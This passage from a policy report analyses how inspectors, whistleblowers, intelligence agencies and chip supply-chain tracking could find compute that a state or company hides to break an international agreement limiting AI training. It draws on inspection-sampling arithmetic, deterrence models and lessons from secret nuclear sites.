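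The factory's total use does rise by a fifth. Parshall assumes that a utility would notice any larger increase, so a violator would need a host with an average load of at least 128 kW. This assumption is optimistic, because in one of Parshall's own tests, a simple check for increases in monthly electricity use missed 17 to 26% of compute sites behind customers one to five times the sites' size. Parshall considers a site behind a larger host impossible to detect directly from electricity data. The United States has about 235,000 possible hosts for a site of 16 chips, and inspectors would have to visit a sample of them without knowing which ones to suspect.

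## How many inspections would find a site that no sensor singles out?

Electricity records can't show which larger customer has a compute site behind its meter, but inspectors can visit possible hosts at random. If the country had only one hidden site, inspectors would have to visit nearly all the possible hosts to be confident of finding it. But a large training run split across small sites needs many hosts, and finding one may be enough.

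### The sampling rule

Suppose there are N possible hosts and k of them hide a site. Inspectors pick n hosts at random and visit each once. Any particular hidden site escapes a visit with probability 1 − n/N, so all k escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^k. If the inspectors want a probability P of finding at least one, they set this equal to 1 − P and solve for n:

n = N × [1 − (1 − P)^(1/k)]

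Parshall applies the rule to a run of 10^26 FLOP on 16-chip sites in the United States. The run needs 131 sites, there are about 235,000 possible hosts, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of a find:

n = 235,000 × [1 − 0.05^(1/131)] ≈ 235,000 × 0.0226 ≈ 5,300

The run would last two years, so this comes to about 2,650 visits a year, equal to 9% of the roughly 30,000 workplace inspections OSHA carries out each year. The inspectors would see only one host in 44.

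If there are more than about ten hidden sites, inspectors must visit roughly n = 3N/k hosts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would then find three on average, which leaves a chance of about 5% that they find none.

If the inspectors spread their visits evenly over the two years, they would have a 53% chance of finding a site within six months and a 78% chance within a year. Finding one early matters because a discovery in the last week would come too late to stop the training.

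The same arithmetic applies to any random audit. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that checking each item with 10% probability catches at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but catches a lone bad item only 10% of the time.

### Smaller sites and smaller runs

The table gives Parshall's results for three sizes of run and three sizes of site. Each cell shows the number of visits per year needed for a 95% chance of finding a hidden site within two years, with the number of hidden sites in brackets.

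| Training run | 16-chip sites (235,000 hosts) | 128-chip sites (21,000 hosts) | 2,048-chip sites (700 hosts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 24,112 (13) | 8,239 (2) | 329 (1) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,649 (131) | 1,627 (18) | 329 (1) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 267 (1,313) | 181 (174) | 77 (12) |

Smaller sites help the violator, but the inspectors' work grows much more slowly than the number of possible hosts. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, moving from 2,048-chip sites to 16-chip sites multiplies the possible hosts by about 340, but it also multiplies the number of sites the violator must hide by about 110, so the inspectors' work grows only three- to fourfold, from 77 visits a year to 267.

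The size of the run makes a bigger difference. A run a tenth the size needs about a tenth as many 16-chip sites, so inspectors must make about ten times as many visits to find one. The training limit therefore matters as much to inspectors as the reporting threshold, because a stricter limit also prohibits smaller runs, which are harder to find.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines the lowest reporting threshold with the lowest training limit, 10^24 FLOP. On Parshall's assumptions, a run of that size needs only two 16-chip sites. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would have to visit 78% of the hosts, or about 91,000 a year. That is three times OSHA's total, so Parshall's encouraging result for 10^26 FLOP does not hold at the draft's limit.

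Better algorithms have the same effect as a stricter limit. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about a ninth of that in two years. The violator would then need about 15 sites instead of 131, and the inspectors would need more than 21,000 visits a year instead of 2,650.

The draft's memory limit for unmonitored sites helps inspectors because it forces the violator to train a smaller model for longer to reach the same performance. Parshall estimates that this raises the number of 16-chip sites needed for a 10^26 FLOP run from 131 to 298 and cuts the necessary visits to 1,172 a year. For 10^27 FLOP, the violator would need 33,838 sites, and ten visits a year would be enough. The table does not account for the limit, because it makes little difference at 10^25 FLOP and a determined state could solder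 extra memory onto its chips.

The table's figure for a 10^25 run on one 2,048-chip site is too optimistic. Parshall gives the inspectors two years in every case, but that site could finish the run in about 71 days. At 329 visits a year, the inspectors would reach about 64 of the 700 hosts by then, which gives them a 9% chance of finding the site. For a 95% chance, they would need to make about 3,400 visits a year. A violator with many small sites can't gain by adding more to finish sooner, because doubling the number of sites halves the time but gives the inspectors twice as many targets.

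### What a visit can miss

Parshall's main results assume that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the site. But the operator could switch the servers off or move them before the inspector arrives, or pass them off as ordinary servers in the host's own server room. Scher and colleagues rate inspections as very useful for sites as small as 100 H100e, but unreliable at 16 H100e.

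If a visit to the right building finds the hidden site with probability d, each site escapes detection with probability 1 − d × n/N, and the inspectors need 1/d times as many visits. At d = 50%, they would need 5,300 visits a year instead of 2,650. The increase is larger for a run on a single site, because the inspectors have to visit every host several times. After four rounds at d = 50%, a lone site would still have a 6% chance of being undetected. Parshall calculates that finding a single 2,048-chip site would take 1,525 visits a year instead of 329.

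Even these figures may be too low, because they assume that a second visit to the same building is as likely to succeed as the first. If one inspector misses a hidden site, the next probably will too. Nobody has measured d for hidden AI servers. A researcher could do so by hiding two servers in a few dozen large buildings and sending in inspectors who don't know which ones.

A temporary power meter might help inspectors. Parshall added the recorded power use of two training jobs to readings from the main supply of a campus building that draws roughly 250 kW. A detector recognised the rhythm of both jobs in every hour tested if the simulated site used only one of the supply's three wires, but it missed one of the jobs most of the time if the site used all three equally. The detector also raised false alarms, usually about one a day, which an inspector would need to follow up.

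Inspectors also may not know what size of site to look for. If they drew all 5,300 visits from the full list of 235,000 hosts, they would have only a 2.3% chance of visiting the one large host that hid 2,048 chips. They would have to inspect large hosts at a higher rate and still cover the small ones. Parshall estimates that covering every size raises the total to 6,748 visits a year for a 10^26 FLOP run and 39,966 for a 10^25 FLOP run. The latter is more inspections than OSHA conducts in a year.

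The number of hosts also depends on how well electricity data rule out smaller buildings. If utilities missed as many sites among those buildings as Parshall's simple screen did, inspectors would need about twice as many visits.

If these problems occurred together and their effects multiplied, finding a 10^26 FLOP run would take around 26,000 to 30,000 visits a year, about ten times the headline result. An agency the size of OSHA could still make that many visits, but it could do nothing else. At 10^25 FLOP, the same problems would require far more visits than it could make.

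### Choosing hosts and using a discovery

Inspectors could favor hosts that seem more likely to hide a site. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) describes models in which inspectors use known characteristics to give some people or items a higher chance of inspection. Suppose a profile correctly placed 80% of the hidden sites in 20% of the hosts. If inspectors visited only those hosts, they would need about 1,300 visits over two years instead of 5,300. But a violator who learned the profile could choose a host that didn't fit it, and the inspectors would then find nothing. To guard against this, inspectors could reserve some visits for a purely random sample.

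The calculation also stops at the first discovery, on the assumption that one site would expose the rest. The result depends on this assumption, because 5,300 visits would find only about three of the 131 sites. If the violator could cut the other sites off from those three in time, the run would lose about 2% of its chips and continue. To find half the sites separately, inspectors would have to visit half the hosts, or nearly 59,000 a year.

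Finding one site could lead inspectors to others, because the sites have to exchange updates and they share staff. A seized server might reveal the addresses it communicates with. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs about one repair visit a year, so one or two technicians would probably maintain the whole network, and investigators could trace their movements. A careful violator could route the updates through intermediaries and hire separate technicians, but then more people would know the secret.

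Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the inspector might not have found anything illegal, because a cluster of up to 16 H100e breaks the rules only if its owner links it to others or uses it for prohibited training. An inspector who found two servers in a factory would have to find out what they were doing and which other machines they worked with. The search would also turn up clusters with honest owners. Requiring owners to register even these small clusters would make an unregistered one suspicious in itself, but it would also extend supervision to more people.

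All the host counts are for the United States, and Parshall gives none for other countries. A country with twice as many hosts would need twice as many visits. More efficient chips would also lengthen the list of hosts, because a site could hide in a building that uses less power. A site with one eight-chip B200 server could hide in a building that averages only 90 kW, while a site with 16 H100s would need one that averages 128 kW.

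Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit enforcement before technical ones do. Random visits are especially likely to run into these problems, because nearly all the owners would be innocent and the inspectors would have no particular reason to suspect any of them.

### When the risk of discovery deters

A 95% chance of discovery is an arbitrary target. In Parshall's main case, with 131 small sites, a 90% chance would take about 2,050 visits a year and a 99% chance about 4,050. Parshall argues that the choice should depend on how a potential violator weighs the risks, and uses a rule from a textbook on inspections by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty. A rational violator cheats only if the expected loss from discovery is smaller than the expected gain from escaping it:

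P × penalty < (1 − P) × gain

Cheating therefore becomes unattractive once

P > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Heavier penalties can replace many inspections. Suppose a company expects a secretly trained model to be worth $1 billion, but would instead lose $250 million in fines and confiscated chips if inspectors found it. To deter the company, inspectors would need more than an 80% chance of finding the model, which would take about 1,440 visits a year. If the penalty were $4 billion, a 20% chance would be enough, which would take about 200 visits a year.

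With a 95% chance of discovery, cheating remains attractive if the gain is more than 19 times the penalty. The chips in 131 sites would cost about $66 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. If losing these chips to confiscation were the only penalty, a violator would still have reason to go ahead with a model worth more than about $1.2 billion. With a 99% chance of discovery, the model would have to be worth more than about $6.5 billion.

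The rule assumes that the violator knows the odds and weighs them rationally. Deterrence depends on how likely the violator thinks discovery is, so an authority might gain from publishing how many inspections it makes and how often they succeed in tests. The penalty must also be credible. For states, the draft by Scher and colleagues provides for sanctions, loss of AI hardware and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. A government that expected a secret model to give it a decisive military advantage might accept the risk at any realistic rate of inspection.

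### Challenge inspections

Thousands of random visits a year are realistic only for a government searching its own territory. Arms control treaties have allowed foreign inspectors far fewer. The New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 inspections a year, according to Wasil and colleagues. A rival government could ask to help choose the buildings for a domestic search, since a state that chose alone could leave out the ones it wanted to protect. Without that role, the rival would have to rely on challenge inspections, in which one state asks to visit a specific place in another at short notice.

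Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues, who modelled theirs on the Chemical Weapons Convention, set out these steps:

1. A state requests an inspection on the basis of credible information, or the agreement's own analysts draw attention to a site.
2. The Executive Council, which governs the agreement, considers the evidence and must approve the inspection by consensus.
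3. The host country must grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from a member state may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave it.
4. Inspectors whom both the requesting and the inspected state have approved carry out the visit. They pass on only what is relevant to the agreement.

Each country would receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council agreed to change the limit.

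The requirement for consensus is a serious weakness. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and the article on challenge inspections makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.

The 24-hour delay matters little for a large data center, because nobody could remove thousands of servers in a day. Two servers would fit in a van, so at the smallest sites an inspection's success would depend on how quickly observers could reach the exits.

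At 20 visits a year, inspecting sites at random is likely to find only the largest facilities. The United States has about fifty industrial sites whose own power use could mask a 20,000-chip facility, and 40 visits over two years would cover 80% of them. The same number of visits would have a 6% chance of reaching a single 2,048-chip site and a 2% chance of reaching at least one of 131 sites with 16 chips each.

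For smaller sites, inspectors need good leads. For a 95% chance of finding at least one site in 40 visits, about one lead in 14 would have to be correct, assuming inspectors always detect the site when they visit the right building. If only one in 100 were correct, the chance would be 33%. Baker and colleagues therefore treat inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplement to whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work.

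## What can expose a facility that a state hides on purpose?

Challenge inspections need good leads, and a government that breaks an agreement will try to keep inspectors from getting any. Koopmanschap and Barten rated each physical search method twice, once for a facility whose owner doesn't try to hide it and once for one whose owner does.

| Method | Does the owner hide the site? | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
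|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | No | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellites | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft | No | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Aircraft | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Electricity data | No | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Electricity data | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If these ratings are right, concealment raises the size at which satellites can reliably find a site from 10,000 H100e to somewhere above 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Chip production figures suggest that a hidden cluster could have at most very roughly a million chips.

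On Parshall's assumptions, a site with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest training limit in the proposals, in about five months. A site with 10,000 would need four years to reach that limit, but only a day and a half to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

The ratings for hidden sites are judgements, because nobody has published a test in which one team hides a data center and another looks for it. All three methods get the same four ratings, which suggests that the ratings reflect a general expectation that hiding works rather than a separate analysis of each method. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves list active concealment among the subjects they did not investigate enough.

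Sensors on the ground would add little to a search. Acoustic and seismic sensors can record the noise and slight ground vibration from fans, pumps and generators, but these signals fade with distance. Even if a sensor could recognise a cooling plant from a kilometre away, covering the United States would take about three million sensors, and other machinery would set many of them off. Koopmanschap and Barten did not estimate a size limit for such sensors, but they expect that concealment could suppress the signals. The sensors are more useful outside a building that inspectors already suspect, where they could help confirm that heavy cooling equipment is running.

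### People who know about the site

The people who work at a hidden facility know about it, even if the state makes the building look ordinary. Baker and colleagues name six main layers of verification, and three of them depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. They treat satellite images, supplier records and financial audits as less robust supplements. The methods that depend on people also need little new technology, so governments could start using them soon.

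Baker and colleagues counted the contributors to three well-known AI models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. They argue that hiding the site adds accomplices, since somebody also has to build it, equip it and keep it running. If n people know the secret and each has a probability p of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is

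1 − (1 − p)^n

The next table applies this formula with two invented values of p.

| People who know | Each reports with 1% probability | Each reports with 0.1% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 287 (GPT-4) | 94% | 25% |
| 529 (Llama 3) | 99.5% | 41% |
| 1,254 (Gemini) | Over 99.9% | 71% |

A team the size of Gemini's would almost certainly leak the secret at the higher rate and might well keep it at the lower one. Nobody knows the true rate for a state AI project, so Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear and say it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

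The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that the rate can be far lower than either value. The Soviet Union ran the programme, Biopreparat, in secret and in violation of the convention it had signed in 1972. Ken Alibek, once its deputy head, put the staff at more than 30,000 at the peak. Western governments had suspicions but got decisive evidence only in 1989, about 15 years after the programme began, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected. If 30,000 people worked there throughout, that is one decisive report in 450,000 person-years. At that rate, 1,254 people working for two years would have only about a 0.6% chance of producing one.

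AI researchers might be more willing to talk than Biopreparat employees were. Many AI researchers have worked abroad or have foreign colleagues, while few Biopreparat employees could leave the country and many knew little about the programme's purpose. But a state could pick its most loyal staff and not tell most of them where the chips are. The people who could give inspectors an address might then be far fewer than those who worked on the model.

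Smaller sites also need fewer insiders. By Parshall's estimate of repair visits, one or two technicians could maintain a whole network of 16-chip sites. Coding agents (AI systems that write and test software largely on their own) reduce the number further by doing much of the work that once needed engineers. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so their contributor counts may overstate how many people a project needs now. A government that only wanted to run a stolen model would need even fewer people.

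A whistleblower programme therefore works best against a large project with many staff. Baker and colleagues propose narrow, non-public reporting channels that protect both commercial secrets and whistleblowers. Protection is hardest when the employer is the state, because it also controls the police and the borders. A credible report can still be very valuable, because it may contain an address. With 20 challenge inspections a year, inspectors needed about one lead in 14 to be correct, and no known sensor method comes close to that rate for small sites.

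### Interviews and intelligence work

Inspectors can also interview people instead of waiting for somebody to come forward. They could ask engineers, purchasing staff and electricians at declared sites about the same events and look for inconsistencies, such as a delivery of servers that one person remembers but that appears in no record. Baker and colleagues think better lie detection might eventually help, but they warn that governments could abuse it. For now, the success of interviews depends on how well the accomplices can lie, and a government that knows who will be questioned can prepare them.

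Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computer networks without the suspected state's permission. But these methods are more adversarial than the others, and third parties have difficulty checking the results. A government that has intercepted a message may not want to reveal how, and other governments may not believe its accusation without seeing the evidence.

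Scher and Thiergart also want intelligence agencies to find out how capable a secret project's models are. They suggest spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international authorities. They also suggest cyber espionage, which they rate as moderately feasible and one to three years away. A model used only inside a secret project is harder to assess than one the public can use, because outsiders can't test it.

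Another approach is to watch for researchers who disappear from public work. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include monitoring researchers' employment, while five include whistleblower protections and six include satellites. Monitoring them would intrude on the lives of many people who had done nothing wrong, and researchers stop publishing for many other reasons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to check limits on research, has a separate group of mechanisms for covert projects and ranks them by informally weighing effectiveness against drawbacks such as the loss of privacy.

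Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, but the three that depend on people can fail for the same reason. If everyone at a site is loyal or frightened, nobody reports it, interviewees tell the same false story, and foreign agencies have trouble recruiting a source. Suppose each of the three methods would expose a hidden site half the time. Together they would expose it 87.5% of the time if they were independent, but only 50% if they all succeeded or failed together. Loyalty has less effect on intercepted communications, so they probably add more to a whistleblower programme than interviews do.

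### Records of purchases and payments

A hidden facility also needs equipment and money. A company would struggle to hide the cost of 10,000 H100s from its auditors, but a large company's auditors could easily overlook the cost of 16. A government can pay for either out of a secret budget. Financial audits and supplier records are therefore more useful against companies than against states.

Public records can still reveal even small purchases. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with company data and trade data from Southeast Asia. It found that between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 Nvidia chips covered by American export restrictions, for $1.7 million. Little-known suppliers bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars.

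That is fewer chips than a 100 H100e site would hold, a size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect every physical method to fail. But these buyers were evading American rules, not Chinese ones, and their purchases appeared in their own government's records. A state hiding a facility from foreign inspectors could keep such contracts out of the public record.

Larger smuggling operations have also left evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, which is a little under half of the median estimate and less than a fifth of the highest. Even the documented cases don't necessarily reveal where the chips are now, so an inspector might know that a state has them without knowing which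 building to visit.

### How secret nuclear sites came to light

Governments have much more experience looking for secret nuclear facilities. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site near Natanz, where construction had begun by 2001. The IAEA's director general visited in February 2003 and saw a pilot plant for enriching uranium with centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that separate its isotopes) and underground halls meant for tens of thousands more. Where the group got its information remains disputed, and Western intelligence agencies had reportedly already been watching the site.

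Iran argued that it was not yet required to declare the plant. Under the rules it then followed, a state had to provide design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA had already asked states to report new facilities as soon as they decided to build them, and Iran accepted this in 2003 but later went back on it. An AI agreement could have the same gap. If owners must declare a facility only once its chips exceed the reporting threshold, leaving a half-finished data center undeclared would not be a violation, even if inspectors found it.

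Fordow, Iran's second enrichment site, lies inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, four days before the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced it publicly. American officials said they had watched the site for several years and had waited to disclose it until they were confident of its purpose. According to the IAEA's report of November 2009, Iran said construction had begun in 2007, but satellite images showed work there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The plant was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, but inspectors found none installed when they visited in October 2009.

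A third case is a building in Syria that Israel bombed in September 2007. American intelligence officials said in April 2008 that it was an almost finished nuclear reactor, and that construction had started in 2001. From above, it looked like an ordinary industrial building. Photographs taken inside, which the United States obtained in 2007, did much to establish what it was.

| Site | Construction under way by | Public disclosure | Evidence that mattered |
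|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | 2001 | August 2002 | An opposition group's announcement, then a visit |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 at the latest | September 2009 | Several years of work by Western intelligence agencies |
| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | April 2008 | Photographs from inside the building |

All three were discovered before they started operating, which is encouraging. In each case, information from people or intelligence agencies helped identify the site more than routine inspections did. Satellite images showed the digging at Fordow years before outsiders could say with confidence what it was for.

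But these are only the cases that came to light, so we can infer little from them about what share of secret sites governments find. Some sites stayed hidden much longer. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared facilities. Inspectors learned the programme's full extent only after Iraq's defeat gave them far greater access. This failure led the IAEA to create the Additional Protocol in 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access to undeclared places.

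Intelligence agencies also raise false alarms. In 2002, the American and British governments said that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq that November and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own search afterwards showed that the inspectors had been right. An accusation about a hidden data center would also need a check by people both sides trust, but Scher and colleagues' draft would let either the United States or China block the check.

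In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded from this history that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI agreement need be no harder than problems states have already managed in nuclear arms control. The preparations include ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete system that governments could quickly extend. Baker was considering AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, so the conclusion does not extend to a site with two servers.

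### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that are very hard to remove completely, so nuclear inspectors can detect it even after a site has been cleaned. Iran extensively renovated a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, before letting inspectors take samples there in 2003. The inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium there. AI chips emit nothing comparable. If the owner of a hidden site removed the servers before inspectors arrived, the inspectors might find heavy wiring and cooling equipment, but no residue that proved what had been there.

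A data center can also start operating sooner than an enrichment plant. Fordow produced its first enriched uranium in the winter of 2011–12, at least five years after construction resumed, which gave intelligence agencies time to study it. The owner of an existing industrial building can install servers much faster. An agency that needed three years to be confident of the building's purpose would be too late to stop a two-year training run.

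Late discovery also does less good for an AI facility than for a secret enrichment plant. If inspectors find the plant, they can account for its uranium and stop it from enriching more. But a trained AI model is a file, and its owner can copy it to other computers before anyone seizes the chips.

Ordinary demand for AI chips also makes hidden facilities harder to detect. Few buyers outside the nuclear industry need uranium centrifuges, so an unexplained order is suspicious in itself. An order for AI chips stands out less because the chips have millions of legitimate uses. The comparison with nuclear verification is more favourable for manufacturing, since only a few companies can make advanced chips.

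### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The most ambitious public estimate of how much AI compute a state could hide accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, delaying AI far more capable than people until 2040. The two governments take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move them to data centers that both can inspect.

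In a supplement on covert projects, the group assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario puts the world total at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The median estimate was about 1.5 million when the scenario came out. That figure does not account for the chance that the United States later finds the project, and the United States could still strongly suspect a violation without unambiguous evidence.

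Two summaries of the plan give similar numbers, but both depend on the group's own analysis, so they don't independently confirm it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of a podcast about the plan, say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that their owners could declare.

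Epoch AI's smuggling figures provide a rough outside check on the AI Futures Project's range. Epoch's median of 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, if the two units are roughly comparable. Excluding the cases in indictments and news reports leaves just under 2%, which is still above the top of the range. But the smugglers had several years and faced weaker controls than the scenario assumes, and many of the smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centers that China would declare under a deal.

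The group treats computing power as a main driver of progress, so it argues that a covert project of this size would still progress slowly. In one branch of its scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e. Legal projects use 200 times as much for AI research and development, about half of the world's 200 million. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a state that hid 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones.

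This argument is about staying ahead of a hidden project, not preventing secret training altogether. On Parshall's assumptions, 500,000 H100e would reach 10^27 FLOP in about a month. Under the plans with a fixed training limit, that would be a serious failure of verification. The AI Futures Project can tolerate it because the legal projects in its scenario continue to grow.

A project of that size would also be hard to hide in one place. With H100s it would draw about 800 MW, almost as much as the largest data center in Epoch AI's catalogue. Its computers would draw about 100 MW if they were as efficient as Epoch AI expects Google's newest Omaha building to be in 2028. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites and electricity data to be only partly effective at finding a deliberately hidden facility with that load, the largest in their table. Splitting the project across several sites would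 make each one less conspicuous but add people and communications that an intelligence agency could find.

The decade-long delay also depends on what the covert project can learn from other projects' research. The AI Futures Project wants to make AI research public, so a secret team could use new algorithms as soon as they appeared. The group therefore proposes restricting progress in algorithms and letting legal projects improve mainly by using more chips, which a covert project can't copy.

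In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter objected that researchers might still discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for spreading such discoveries. Another replied that if the American and Chinese governments both knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run many advanced AI systems without the other knowing. The AI Futures Project's estimate of the hidden share could then be right and still offer little protection, because even a small fraction of the world's chips would be enough to run such systems.

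Another critic was less worried about covert projects and guessed that espionage would have a more than 70% chance of uncovering one if governments feared AI enough to dismantle the chip supply chain. No published model supports this estimate. Under the deterrence rule in Avenhaus and Canty's textbook, a 70% chance of discovery would deter a government only if it expected to gain less than about 2.3 times what it would lose if caught.

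The AI Futures Project presents its own numbers as tentative. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Larsen thinks more work could greatly improve the analysis and might identify new ways to prevent, deter or detect such projects.

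## Why are chips and chip factories easier to monitor than buildings?

A hidden data center can be almost anywhere, but a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. An authority that knows how many chips those factories have made can work out how many are missing, even if it doesn't know where they are.

### Three tasks for an authority

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under supervision. This gives an authority three tasks:

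| Task | Complete when | Last resort | Effect of a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep supervised chips within the rules | No supervised facility breaks the agreement | Switch the facility off | More owners and higher costs |
| Keep new chips under supervision | Every new AI chip goes to a supervised facility | Stop making chips | Theft gets easier, and secret factories eventually become possible |
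| Find hidden capacity | No facility above the threshold is unknown | None | Sites are harder to recognise and resemble more buildings |

If inspectors can't tell what the chips in a supervised facility are computing, the operator can cut the power and the inspectors can check that it stays off. If governments can't follow new chips to their destination, they can halt production. There is no similar last resort for an undeclared facility, because someone has to find it before it can be switched off. Cutting the power and halting production would both be extremely expensive, so governments might refuse to do either. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether these measures are technically possible.

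The threshold also matters less for the first two tasks because an inspector can follow a known chip whether it belongs to a group of 16 or one of 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail first.

### Following chips instead of data centers

Scher and Thiergart give three reasons for tracking chips. First, a state could probably hide the smaller data centers that distributed training makes possible. It wouldn't have to power them from the grid. The US Navy, for example, has at least 100 reactors that can each supply tens of megawatts or more.

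Their second reason is that an AI agreement concerns AI chips, and most data centers have few or none. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, more than 80% of data center electricity went to computing other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but a rule that opened every data center above 5 MW to inspectors would still include many irrelevant ones. Some of these would house classified government networks, which governments would be reluctant to show to foreigners.

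Third, AI chips come from a narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring data centers too, and think this might be enough for a government regulating its own companies.

### Where AI chips come from

Chip factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light machines to print the finest patterns on silicon. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data very quickly. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

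Finally, a factory has to mount the processor and memory on a base that connects them. TSMC has no competitor of comparable scale in this step, called advanced packaging. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories necessary for making AI chips.

An authority could check one company's figures against another's. Each H100, for instance, uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If a packaging plant reported 100,000 H100s but had received 600,000 stacks, it would have to explain what happened to the other 100,000 stacks.

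Most of these companies are also outside the United States and China. A government that breaks an agreement can falsify its own electricity records, but it can't easily alter delivery records in Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands. Both countries would still have to trust those records, which may be hard for China because it does not recognise Taiwan's government.

Outside researchers already benefit from this concentration. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips had gone, since almost all advanced chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. By this estimate, the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

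Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories.

### What China makes itself

China has its own supply chain. Huawei designs Ascend AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make their processors without EUV machines, which export controls prevent it from buying. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, attributed much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 to a stockpile of processors from TSMC. It forecast that SMIC's capacity would soon stop being the main limit on that output.

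Huawei still makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each one is slower, so Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They predict that Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but think export controls will probably keep it from catching up. Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

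Even a 25th of Nvidia's output would be more than 250,000 H100e a year, since the world added about 13 million H100e in 2025, most of them from Nvidia. On Parshall's assumptions, that many chips, if missed by inspectors, could reach 10^27 FLOP in about two months. Inspectors would therefore need access to SMIC's factories as well as TSMC's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that manufacturing won't stay concentrated enough for such controls for much longer.

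### Following each chip

A chain of custody is a continuous record of who holds an item. For an AI chip, the record would begin at the factory and include every handover during testing, packaging and server assembly, until the chip reached a supervised facility. A registry would then list its serial number, owner and location. Koopmanschap and Barten would also generally forbid transfers to owners outside the system.

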